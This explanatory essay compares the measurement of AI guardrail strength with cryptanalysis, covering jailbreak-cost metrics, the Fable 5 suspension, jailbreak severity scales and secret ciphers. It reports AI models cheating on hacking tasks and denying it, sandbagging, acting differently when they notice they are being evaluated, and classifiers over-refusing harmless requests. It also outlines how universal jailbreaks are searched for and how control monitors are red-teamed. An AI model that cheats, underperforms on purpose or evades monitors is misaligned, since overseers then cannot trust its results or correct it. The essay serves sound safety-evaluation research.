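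A hired tester has a conflict of interest that a bounty hunter, who earns more by finding a break, doesn't have. A firm on a fixed fee earns the same whether or not it finds one, and it may want the developer to hire it again. The security company Gray Swan, for example, sells tests to developers and also compares the safeguards of many models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", the document that describes a new model. Gray Swan has an independence policy and promises to publish every result on the tracker, which reduces the concern but doesn't remove it.

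### What testers need to report

If a developer announces only that outside experts found no serious problems, readers can't estimate how likely the test was to find any that existed. They also need to know what access the experts had, how many hours they worked, how skilled they were, when they stopped and what they counted as success.

Expert testers often have little time and limited access to the model. Some told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Several groups often share one connection to the model, with a cap on the number of requests. If a team reaches the cap on the second morning of a five-day test, reporting only the five days greatly overstates the work done.

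Testers should also say whether they tried the model with its safeguards off. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from FAR.AI, recommends that companies report results both with and without safeguards. If a model gives no dangerous answers, the guardrail may have blocked them, or the model may have been unable to produce them. In the second case, the test provides no evidence about the guardrail.

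Suppose a guardrail has a break, and any one test has an even chance of finding it. If a developer commissions three independent tests, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will miss the break. The developer can then publish only that test's report without saying anything false. Readers can allow for this only if they know how many tests the developer commissioned and whether it decided in advance to publish them all. They also need to know the stopping rule, because a team that stops at its first break will report one break however many the guardrail has.

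Definitions of success vary even more. Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. FAR.AI looks for an attack that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a field. The UK institute looks for an attack that reliably gets answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. A guardrail could do badly by the first definition and well by the other two.

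Whatever the definition, skilled testers with enough time nearly always succeed. By December 2025, when the UK AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. Because testing only whether a system can be broken therefore reveals little, testers have begun to measure how much effort a break takes. This can distinguish a guardrail that fails in minutes from one that takes an expert a week to break.

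### Factoring records

Cryptographers have long measured how much computation it takes to attack RSA. An RSA public key contains a large number, N, which is the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the secret key. Nobody has publicly factored a number as large as those in normal use. Researchers instead factor smaller ones from a public list of challenges and publish how they did it.

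In early 2020 a team factored an 829-bit number after several months of computing. One of its members, Nadia Heninger, said in *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) that regular records are "necessary to update cryptographic security parameters and key size recommendations". The team's record stood until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number 16 days later.

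According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Lu used Cognition's AI agent Devin, and Weis used Claude. The agents adapted existing software to run on graphics processors and used otherwise idle machines. An early report in Scientific American had said that Lu apparently did not use AI.

Analysts can extrapolate from these records because they know roughly how the work grows with the size of the number. For the best published method on an ordinary computer, it grows approximately as

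exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

where ln is the natural logarithm. *New RSA number factored* converts Lu's 862 bits into a security level of 74 bits. The same conversion gives 72 bits for the 2020 record, 75 for Weis's number, 80 for a 1,024-bit key and 110 for a 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today. A 1,024-bit key should therefore take about 30 times as much work as Weis's number. Many organisations with large data centres could manage that, as Weis pointed out. A 2,048-bit key should take about 35 billion times as much.

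Extrapolating from factoring records works well partly because anyone can check a record by dividing the number by the claimed factor, and because factoring a larger number is the same problem with more work. The extrapolation would fail if somebody found a much better method, as happened to SIKE, but the 2026 records were set without one, using better software and spare machines. The formula predicts how much more work a larger number takes, but not how quickly the price of that work can fall.

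Developers can't strengthen a guardrail by a predictable amount, as they can a cipher by lengthening its key. A model's general ability is also a poor guide to how well it resists attack. In a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The institute thinks resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. Testers therefore have to measure separately how much effort it takes to break each guardrail.

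### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 gives this cost in dollars. Timm and colleagues assembled their 1,500 attacks from 67 known techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. To save money, they first tested each attack on eight harmful requests per field. If it worked on at least four, they tried it on 24 others. If it worked on half of those, they tried it on the full set of 72, where it had to work on at least 75%.

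The random search cost an average of $58 per universal jailbreak it found for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes $58 as enough to get harmful information from Grok in every field. That overstates the finding, because $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one field, and the random search found none for biology on any model.

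The cost depends heavily on how the attacker is assumed to work. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues consider an attacker who tries one attack at a time. The attacker tests each attack on a few requests, tests the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first that passes. For the four fields in which Grok was vulnerable, this attacker would pay between $102 and $206. For Gemini, the range is $307 to $581. Without the first test on a few requests, attacking the most expensive field on Gemini would cost about $6,200.

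Even the order of the fields by cost can change. Cybersecurity is the cheapest field in which to break Grok in the announcement, at $24, but the most expensive of the four in the appendix, at $206. Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini under every set of assumptions that Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking of the models deserves more confidence than the prices.

The appendix also raises the estimated cost when the successful attacks resemble each other. Ten equally successful attacks that overlap by half count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8 distinct attacks, which raises the estimate by a factor of 5.5. This is hard to justify for a random search. If ten of 1,000 attacks work, someone who tries them in random order will need 91 tries on average to find the first, however similar the ten are. The similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to stop all ten with one fix.

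### When every attack fails

Timm and colleagues had no successes to average for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so they used a standard statistical rule to bound the success rate. If each attack works with probability p, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)^n. This is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if all n attacks fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 3/n. For the 1,000 random attacks, that limit is 0.3%, so an attacker who drew from the same pool would need at least 333 tries on average to succeed.

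Timm and colleagues use this method to estimate that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 on average to find a universal jailbreak in either model, if one exists. A lucky attacker could pay much less. If the success rate were exactly 0.3%, the chance of finding a jailbreak within the first 100 tries would be 26%. The same minimum applies to both models in all five fields, and to Grok and Gemini in biology, because it reflects the size of the test more than the strength of any guardrail. If FAR.AI had run ten times as many attacks and they had all failed, the minimum would have been about $142,000.

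The rule holds only if the trials are independent and resemble what attackers will do. Attacks built from the same 67 techniques are not fully independent. If the 1,000 attacks were equivalent to only 100 independent ones, the limit on the success rate would be 3% instead of 0.3%. FAR.AI's adjustment for similar attacks doesn't correct this, because it covers only successful attacks. The resemblance to real attackers is also doubtful, because FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, and a single red-teamer designed the 500 expert attacks. The $14,200 limit therefore applies only to attackers who search the way FAR.AI did.

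Grading errors can also make a guardrail look stronger. Three automatic graders had to agree before an answer counted as harmful. Timm and colleagues compared the graders' verdicts with human ones on 600 answers. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes, but missed 23.6% of real successes. If they missed successes at the same rate for every attack, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the required 75%.

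In biology the graders missed a third of the real successes. If those misses were spread evenly across attacks, an attack that always worked would score only about 67%. They must have been somewhat uneven, because ten expert attacks on the older Grok 4.3 did qualify in biology. But the graders may be part of the reason the random search found no biological jailbreak. Factoring records don't have this problem, because anyone can verify one by multiplying the factors.

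Some comparisons of models leave out the cost of an attack. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a safety index that measures how often models refuse harmful requests, including under common adversarial techniques. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index also rewards models for answering similar harmless requests, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. FAR.AI's price has no such safeguard. But a refusal rate doesn't measure how much work an attacker would need to get past the refusals, so a buyer worried about a determined attacker needs both figures.

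### Hours of expert work

The UK institute measures the effort an attack takes in hours of expert work. It compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a public attack on the first system, but more than seven hours to attack the second, which required developing a new method. At the $125 an hour that Schneier once suggested for a cryptanalyst, the cost rose from about $21 to more than $875.

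The institute calls this a 40-fold difference, but it comes from one search on each system, and the time needed to find something rare varies a great deal by chance. If the two systems had been equally hard to break and discoveries came at random, the second search would have taken at least 40 times as long as the first in about one case in 41. The improvement is probably real, especially since a public attack broke the first system, but its true size could be far from 40-fold.

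Davies called time a "pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones. For one model, experts needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, so a company that quotes only its best figure can give a very misleading impression of the whole guardrail. Among recent models from different companies, the time for the same kind of request ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

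The hours spent on an attack also leave out the attackers' preparation. Davies's team had spent two years attacking guardrails, and it developed more sophisticated attacks each time developers improved their defences. If such a team takes seven hours to break the guardrails on each of two successive models, the second model's guardrails are probably stronger, because the attackers have improved in the meantime. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than an expert. It also warns that getting a model to answer doesn't establish that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

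The $875 is much less than FAR.AI's limit of $14,200, although the second system was one of the better defended of its time. The figures concern different models, and guardrails have improved since 2025. The attackers also differed, since the institute's expert could study the target and invent a new attack, while FAR.AI's program worked through a list. A developer who wants to know whether a guardrail is strong enough should ask what an attack would cost each kind of attacker.

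### The chance of a break per attempt

Gray Swan's tracker gives a third kind of figure, the chance that one attempt will get past a model's safeguards. Each attempt seeks help with chemical or biological weapons, in either a single message or a longer conversation. Gray Swan collects attacks through public competitions and keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. The table shows its figures from early December 2026 for three models released in November. The columns for 100 attempts are calculations that assume the attempts are independent.

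| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, 100 attempts | Biological, one attempt | Biological, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 76% | 2.9% | 95% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 90% | 3.3% | 97% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 99.7% | 6.2% | 99.8% |

Attempts to break GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons fail 98.6% of the time. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.986^100, or 24%, so the chance of at least one break is 76%. That chance passes 50% after 50 attempts. By this calculation, a 1.4% success rate per attempt means poor protection against anyone who can keep trying, though one answer is much less useful to an attacker than a universal jailbreak.

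Real attempts are not independent, so the chance of breaking a randomly chosen request within 100 attempts lies somewhere between 1.4% and 76%. It would be 76% if attempts were independent. It would be 1.4% if that share of requests always succeeded and the rest never did, because repeating an attempt would then make no difference. Testers can find the actual figure only by repeating attempts and publishing the results, as Anthropic did for prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5.

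Success also depends on the attacker. In Gray Swan's competition figures for 26 models, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 people, or 26%, ever succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Some of the others may have tried only a few times, but the people who succeeded averaged 133 successes each. The average rate is therefore too high for a typical user and too low for a skilled one, so developers would learn more from the rate for the best participants.

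### Whether testers match the attackers they stand in for

The number of hours a red team needs to break a guardrail depends on the team's skill as well as on the guardrail. Most people who try to misuse a chatbot are probably less skilled than a professional red team, so they would probably need longer. But after a launch, attackers as a group have far more time than the testers had. Suppose testers make 10,000 attempts and all of them fail. The success rate is then below 0.03% with 95% confidence, assuming that later attempts are similar. If attackers make a million such attempts, a rate just under that limit would still give them almost 300 successes.

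AI is making attackers more capable, at least in computer security. The testing company Irregular gave two OpenAI models hacking challenges that each had a security objective to reach but no planted weakness to find. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved 63% and 39%. Neither solved any in the top category. OpenAI's *Safety overview* says that GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

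These results concern hacking rather than guardrails, but a model that can plan an attack on a network and recover from its mistakes could probably also help someone search for jailbreaks. The cost of an attack can then fall even if the guardrail stays the same, as the cost of factoring did. Testers should therefore say which AI tools they used and repeat the test when much better ones appear. They can use the same tools as attackers, but Axios reports that the computing needed for large security tests is becoming too expensive for some testers.

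The mismatch can be worse for a control protocol, because the monitored model may be more capable than the people testing the monitor. Testers have to imitate a model trying to get past the monitor, either by writing examples of misconduct themselves or by telling a model to misbehave. The UK AI Security Institute has begun to red-team the monitors that AI companies use internally, and in November 2026 it warned that the choice of attack strategy can make such tests misleading.

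If testers use a weaker model as the attacker, they will probably overestimate how well the monitor resists attack. If they use the monitored model itself, they have to rely on it to perform at its full ability. Some models can deliberately underperform when told to, which researchers call sandbagging. The institute found that classifiers trained on a small model's internal activity detected sandbagging well, but were less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task. Monitors that read the model's output also did worse as tasks got harder, partly because deliberate failures look like honest mistakes.

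The institute also used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of its past tests for models reasoning about underperforming on purpose, and found none. By the rule above, the rate of cases that the monitor would detect is at most about 0.11%. If it would detect only 30% of cases, the limit on the overall rate is about 0.37%. If models can underperform on purpose without writing anything about it, the search provides almost no limit. In a few of the tests, a model noticed that the institute was evaluating it and acted differently.

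More recent models have distorted their tests in another way, by cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a UK institute study cheated on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Cheating can raise a score while sandbagging lowers it, so testers can't assume they know whether a model's score is too high or too low. They have to examine what the model did as well as whether it succeeded.

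Testers can partly make up for a weaker stand-in by giving it advantages, such as a full description of the monitor and many attempts with feedback after each one. They could also follow the example of the factoring records by running the same monitor against a series of increasingly able models and recording how often each gets past it. If the success rate rose smoothly with ability, they could estimate how the monitor would do against a model slightly more able than any in the series. The estimate would not hold if the more able model thought of a kind of attack the others had never tried.

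## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the grading of breaks

Testers can measure how much work it takes to break a guardrail only if they have agreed on what counts as a break. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government had no such agreement about Claude Fable 5, and a dispute over one narrow jailbreak left users without the model for almost three weeks.

### The launch and the order to suspend access

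Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It also gave a few trusted organisations the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, called Mythos 5, for defensive security work. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75*, the company had decided in April that a similarly capable model, Mythos Preview, was too good at finding software flaws for general release. The safety of releasing Fable 5 to the public therefore depended on its guardrail. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the cybersecurity part of that guardrail.

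According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None found a universal jailbreak. Bansal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* mentions a bounty in which more than 1,000 hours of testing also found none. If testers found universal jailbreaks at the same rate as participants in Anthropic's 2025 demo, they would have a 24% chance of finding one in 1,000 hours, and probably a lower chance against a stronger guardrail. The whole campaign is stronger evidence than the bounty alone, but "thousands of hours" is too vague for a similar calculation. FAR.AI's tests in July also found no universal jailbreak.

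Anthropic said at the launch that narrow jailbreaks of the guardrail would exist and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had placed both models under export controls. The controls covered every foreign national, including US residents and Anthropic employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) was running a script that sent the model a greeting once a minute, and the script received its first error message at 9:59 pm. The administration had never before ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model.

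### What the government knew and what Anthropic answered

The government has explained its concern only in outline. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) identifies the company as Amazon and the model as Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had got past the safeguards, and Fable 5 had then identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The administration also accused Anthropic of "recklessness", according to the headline of Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

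The concern was reasonable on its face. As the Center for AI Safety points out, Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous to release. If people could easily get past the safeguards, the public would in effect have that version. But a single report of a narrow bypass doesn't establish that this is easy, because it doesn't show how much of the model's ability an attacker could reach.

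Anthropic replied the same evening that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known. It said other public models could find them without any bypass, and that recalling models over findings like these would essentially halt all new releases by the leading developers.

Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. In its own tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model.

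These tests are good evidence that Amazon's researchers obtained nothing from Fable 5 that they could not have obtained elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have unlocked. Suppose the report contained five vulnerabilities, a random sample of those the technique could find. If weaker models can find all five, we can be 95% confident only that those models would miss fewer than 45% of the rest, since 0.55^5 is about 0.05. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to its strongest models, but it has not published tests that would show this for harder targets.

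Most outside specialists who spoke publicly seem to have agreed with the company. Dozens of practitioners told CyberScoop that the controls were misguided (*Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). Schneier (2026) argued in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* that restricting one model would not help, because the danger comes from the general rise in what AI can do.

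The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing AI models, was the obvious referee. According to Anthropic, which gave no figures, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the episode and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, and the Center for AI Safety cites reports that officials told CAISI shortly before the launch to stop publishing its evaluations. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the controls had not gone through interagency review and that the rules did not require it.

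So the public heard from a company that wanted to sell the model and a department that had banned its export, but from no neutral body. Independent researchers could not easily provide a neutral account. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an AI Frontiers article by testers, says that developers often provide no clear way to report a jailbreak, so the testers have had to contact people they knew inside the companies.

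The dispute ended without settling who had been right. Lutnick let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He based the decision on an evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means that a product reaches a user who should not have it. In a letter quoted in Alberto's *Fable is Back*, Lutnick noted that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on releases of future models and reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Alberto calls the arrangement an "undisclosed government audit of safeguards". Neither the announcement nor the letter, as quoted, contains a finding on how serious the bypass was.

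Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. This figure measures performance against one known attack, so it is only weak evidence that the classifier will block the next one. Developers of image classifiers have often repaired a defence against a known attack, only for a slight variation to break it.

### The safety margin

Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass had reached only the guardrail's safety margin. The company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an error near the boundary does little damage.

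For example, suppose the classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for apparent danger, and requests are harmful from 80 up. If the threshold is also 80, a trick that lowers scores by 20 points lets through harmful requests that would have scored from 80 to just under 100. If the threshold is 50, the same trick lets through only requests that would have scored from 50 to just under 70, all of them harmless. To get any harmful request answered, an attacker would need a trick that lowers scores by more than 30 points.

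Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. Its classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that professionals also do legitimately, such as developing exploits. They are meant to allow benign work, such as debugging. The margin lies mostly in the fourth group, low-risk security tasks, many of which the classifiers also block. Anthropic counts searching for vulnerabilities as high-risk if other widely available models could not easily find the same flaws, and as low-risk otherwise.

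The safety margin also causes honest users' requests to be blocked. Bansal reports that the guardrail sent fewer than 5% of requests to a weaker model. If the rate were close to 5% and one request in 10,000 were harmful, at least 499 of every 500 blocked requests would be false alarms. Anthropic's production classifiers for weapons flagged only 0.05% of requests in an earlier test, though they covered a narrower subject. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model, and gives the question "What is protein?" as an example. The classifier Anthropic added after the suspension raised even more false alarms, especially in routine coding and debugging, which are much of what people buy the model for.

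A better classifier can reduce false alarms. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic later changed the biology filter so that it blocked many fewer harmless requests. Anthropic chose a wider cybersecurity margin for the next version, Fable 5.1, because the model was more capable, but Anthropic reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

The guardrail's margin resembles the spare rounds in a cipher, because an attack can make some progress before it does any harm. The spare rounds of AES slow it slightly, but every message still decrypts correctly. Widening a guardrail's margin causes more wrong refusals, so the developer faces much stronger pressure to narrow it again.

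Spare rounds are also easier to measure than a safety margin, because anyone can read how many rounds the best attack reaches. To measure how far a jailbreak got into a safety margin, somebody has to judge how harmful the answers were, and for Fable 5 that was mostly the developer. A safety margin also protects only against tricks that mislead the classifier slightly. Every attack on AES has to pass through every round, but an attacker who makes a harmful request look entirely innocent gets past a wide margin as easily as a narrow one.

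A government that treats every bypass alike will also tend to punish the more cautious developer, which gives developers an incentive to be less cautious. A guardrail with a wide margin is supposed to block more requests, so testers have more ways to show that it failed. If Anthropic had let Fable 5 look for simple vulnerabilities freely, as other companies let their models do, Amazon's researchers might have had no bypass to report.

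### A severity scale from 0 to 4

Anthropic concluded that the industry needed an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. In early July it published a draft scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It was working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a level.

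| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools can do as much | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | On how many targets and kinds of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work is it to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
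| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public or very easy to find |

The levels are 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders may raise the calculated level, for example if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

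Adding the scores makes sense if one point on any axis multiplies the risk by a similar amount, since adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers. Multiplication also explains why the grader stops and assigns level 0 if the capability gain is zero, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds no risk, so the product is zero whatever the other factors are.

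Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have scored well above zero, but one that gets a model to find the same flaw today is graded level 0 because every security scanner already detects it.

By this rule, the bypass that led to the suspension was presumably also level 0, since Anthropic found that weaker models could do as much. Anthropic helped write the scale after the dispute and had a strong interest in that result. Still, the principle is sensible, and the company had already made the same argument on the evening of the suspension. The scale's more serious problem is that the grade depends almost entirely on the first axis, which somebody has to measure. A grader who picks the wrong models for comparison,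 or tries only the easy vulnerabilities, can score a serious finding as level 0.

The moving baseline also hides risks that several companies create together. If five companies' guardrails all leak the same dangerous ability, each company can cite the other four and score its own leak as zero. That score accurately measures what one more leak adds, and recalling only one of the five models would be unfair. But an attacker can still use any of them, which is close to Schneier's objection. A government concerned with the total danger would need a different measure.

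The fourth axis, discoverability, departs from Kerckhoffs's assumption that the enemy knows the system. A jailbreak gets a lower score if its finder keeps it secret, although another attacker may find it independently the next day. Secrecy gives a company more time to make a repair, so discoverability is useful for judging how fast the company must act, but it is a poor measure of how weak the guardrail is.

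In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, proposed its own grading scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a system that grades a jailbreak by its capability gain, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. These criteria correspond to Anthropic's first three axes. A scale from the whole industry is better than one from the company in the dispute, though the Forum's members would still be grading failures of their own products.

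The Forum based its system on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) had already looked for lessons about scoring jailbreaks in two decades of experience with CVSS and with later systems such as EPSS. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw soon, which a severity score doesn't measure. CVSS's basic score can stay valid for years because it describes an unchanging flaw in a known program. A jailbreak's score needs a date because it depends on what rival models can do that month, and graders would have to repeat the comparison whenever a much better model became freely available. A simple check on either scale would be to have several graders score the same reports independently and see how often they agree.

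### What cryptographers count as a break

Cryptographers hold ciphers to a much stricter standard. They consider a cipher broken in the academic sense once someone shows how to attack it with noticeably less work than trying every key, even if no computer could ever carry out the attack. The 2011 attack on AES meets this definition. A similar finding would get level 0 on Anthropic's scale because it gives attackers nothing they can use.

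Cryptographers can apply the strict definition without judging harm or looking at what other ciphers do, so they seldom argue about whether an attack counts. The definition also gives early warning, as the attacks on reduced versions of DES did.

Cryptographers decide whether an attack counts as a break separately from how to respond to it. To choose a response, they ask how much work the attack needs, whether it is likely to improve and what could replace the scheme. AES stayed in use after the 2011 attack, whereas HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme, which nobody depended on yet.

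In the Fable 5 dispute, both sides treated these two decisions as one. The government took the existence of a bypass as enough reason to withdraw the model. Anthropic argued soundly that the bypass did no harm, but went on to call the whole affair a misunderstanding. By a cryptographer's standard, the guardrail had failed, because Fable 5 answered requests that its classifiers should have blocked. But the failure was too small to justify withdrawing the model, at least on the evidence that either side has published.

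AI developers can't adopt the strict definition, however. Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so every guardrail would count as broken and the word would no longer distinguish good guardrails from bad ones. Developers could instead work in the same order as cryptographers, stating before launch what a guardrail should block, then recording every failure against that statement and grading it afterwards. Reports of level 0 failures would then still be useful, much as attacks on seven rounds of AES are, because a growing number of them might show that attackers were getting closer to something harmful.

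Companies are already changing how they report their tests. Before the suspension, Anthropic said that testers had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity". If that means level 4, the statement could be true even if testers found many jailbreaks at level 3, so readers also need to know how many were found at each level and how much effort went into looking for them.

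### The release pause of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

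Press reports partly confused the release pause with another decision in the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which was to delay training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks to tighten security and improve alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the training delay and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The training delay provisionally ends in January, while the release pause depends on the classifiers.

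The severity scale suggests why a guardrail that was good enough for Fable 5 might not be enough for its successor. If a jailbreak gets the same kind of request past the same classifier, but the new model can find flaws that no other tool can, the capability gain rises from zero to a serious level. Developers therefore have to raise the standard for a guardrail as their models improve, even if attackers learn nothing new.

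The government had stopped a release in June over a bypass that the developer considered trivial. In November the developer stopped its own releases without pointing to any particular bypass. That decision was costly and is a sign that the company takes the problem seriously. But Amodei does not say in the quoted passage what the standard is or how far the classifiers fell short of it. Without a published standard, customers and governments will have to rely on the company's judgment of when the classifiers are ready.

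## Secrecy, disclosure and who is allowed to test

Anthropic has described how it builds its classifiers but has not released them. If it published them, as NIST published the candidates for AES, outsiders could judge whether they are ready. Secrecy hinders attackers, but it also weakens the evidence from testing, because testers can find only what their access allows and report only what their contracts permit. Cryptographers mostly favour openness, partly because of what happened to ciphers whose designers kept them secret.

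### Secret ciphers that outsiders reconstructed

In 2008, about 200 million MIFARE Classic contactless cards were in use worldwide for opening office doors and paying fares. The MIFARE Classic had roughly 85% of the market, and London's Oyster card used it. The manufacturer, NXP, encrypted the card's messages with CRYPTO1, a cipher whose design it kept secret.

In *Dismantling MIFARE Classic*, Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues (2008) explain how they reconstructed the card's cipher from the messages between cards and readers. They built a device that cost about €40, imitated a card and could set the cipher's starting state. They worked out which bits of that state affected the output by changing one bit at a time and checking whether the first encrypted bit changed. Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz had already recovered part of the design by slicing up a chip and photographing it under a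 microscope.

The cipher was poorly designed. Its output depends on only 20 of the 48 bits in its state, all in odd-numbered positions, so an attacker can work out the two halves of the state separately. An ordinary computer can do this in under a second, using two tables of about half a million entries each instead of searching through 281 trillion keys. Reviewers would probably have noticed the problem quickly, since within three months of Nohl and Plötz's first presentation, the team announced that it could recover keys. Garcia and colleagues conclude that secrecy produced "a less well-vetted system that is prone to mistakes".

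NXP asked a court to stop the publication, and the judge refused in July 2008, according to Radboud University's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* (2008). Seven years after publication, the Mifare Classic was still the most widely deployed contactless smart card in the world, according to Meijer and Verdult's *Ciphertext-only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards* (2015).

Mobile phones had a similar history. GSM, the most widely used mobile system of its time, encrypted calls with the A5/1 cipher, or with a deliberately weaker version, A5/2, where export rules barred the original. *Instant Ciphertext-Only Cryptanalysis of GSM Encrypted Communication* (Barkan, Biham and Keller, 2008) reports that people could see the designs only if they needed to and had signed a non-disclosure agreement. An outline of A5/1 leaked in 1994, and in 1999 Marc Briceno reconstructed both ciphers from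 a phone. Other researchers broke A5/2 almost immediately. *Real Time Cryptanalysis of A5/1 on a PC* (Biryukov, Shamir and Wagner, 2001) then showed that one computer could extract an A5/1 key in real time, when about 130 million people relied on the cipher.

The industry published the design of the next cipher, A5/3, in 2002. But phones used the same key with every cipher, so an attacker could make a phone use A5/2, recover the key and decrypt calls encrypted with A5/3.

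Secrecy did not cause all these weaknesses. Governments restricted the export of strong encryption and might have insisted on a weak cipher even if its design were public. We also can't calculate how often secret ciphers fail, because those nobody has reconstructed leave no public record. The NSA keeps some of its ciphers secret, but it employs enough codebreakers to review them properly. The lesson about secrecy applies most clearly to a company that has few expert reviewers and gives every customer a device that contains the design.

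### The argument for publishing

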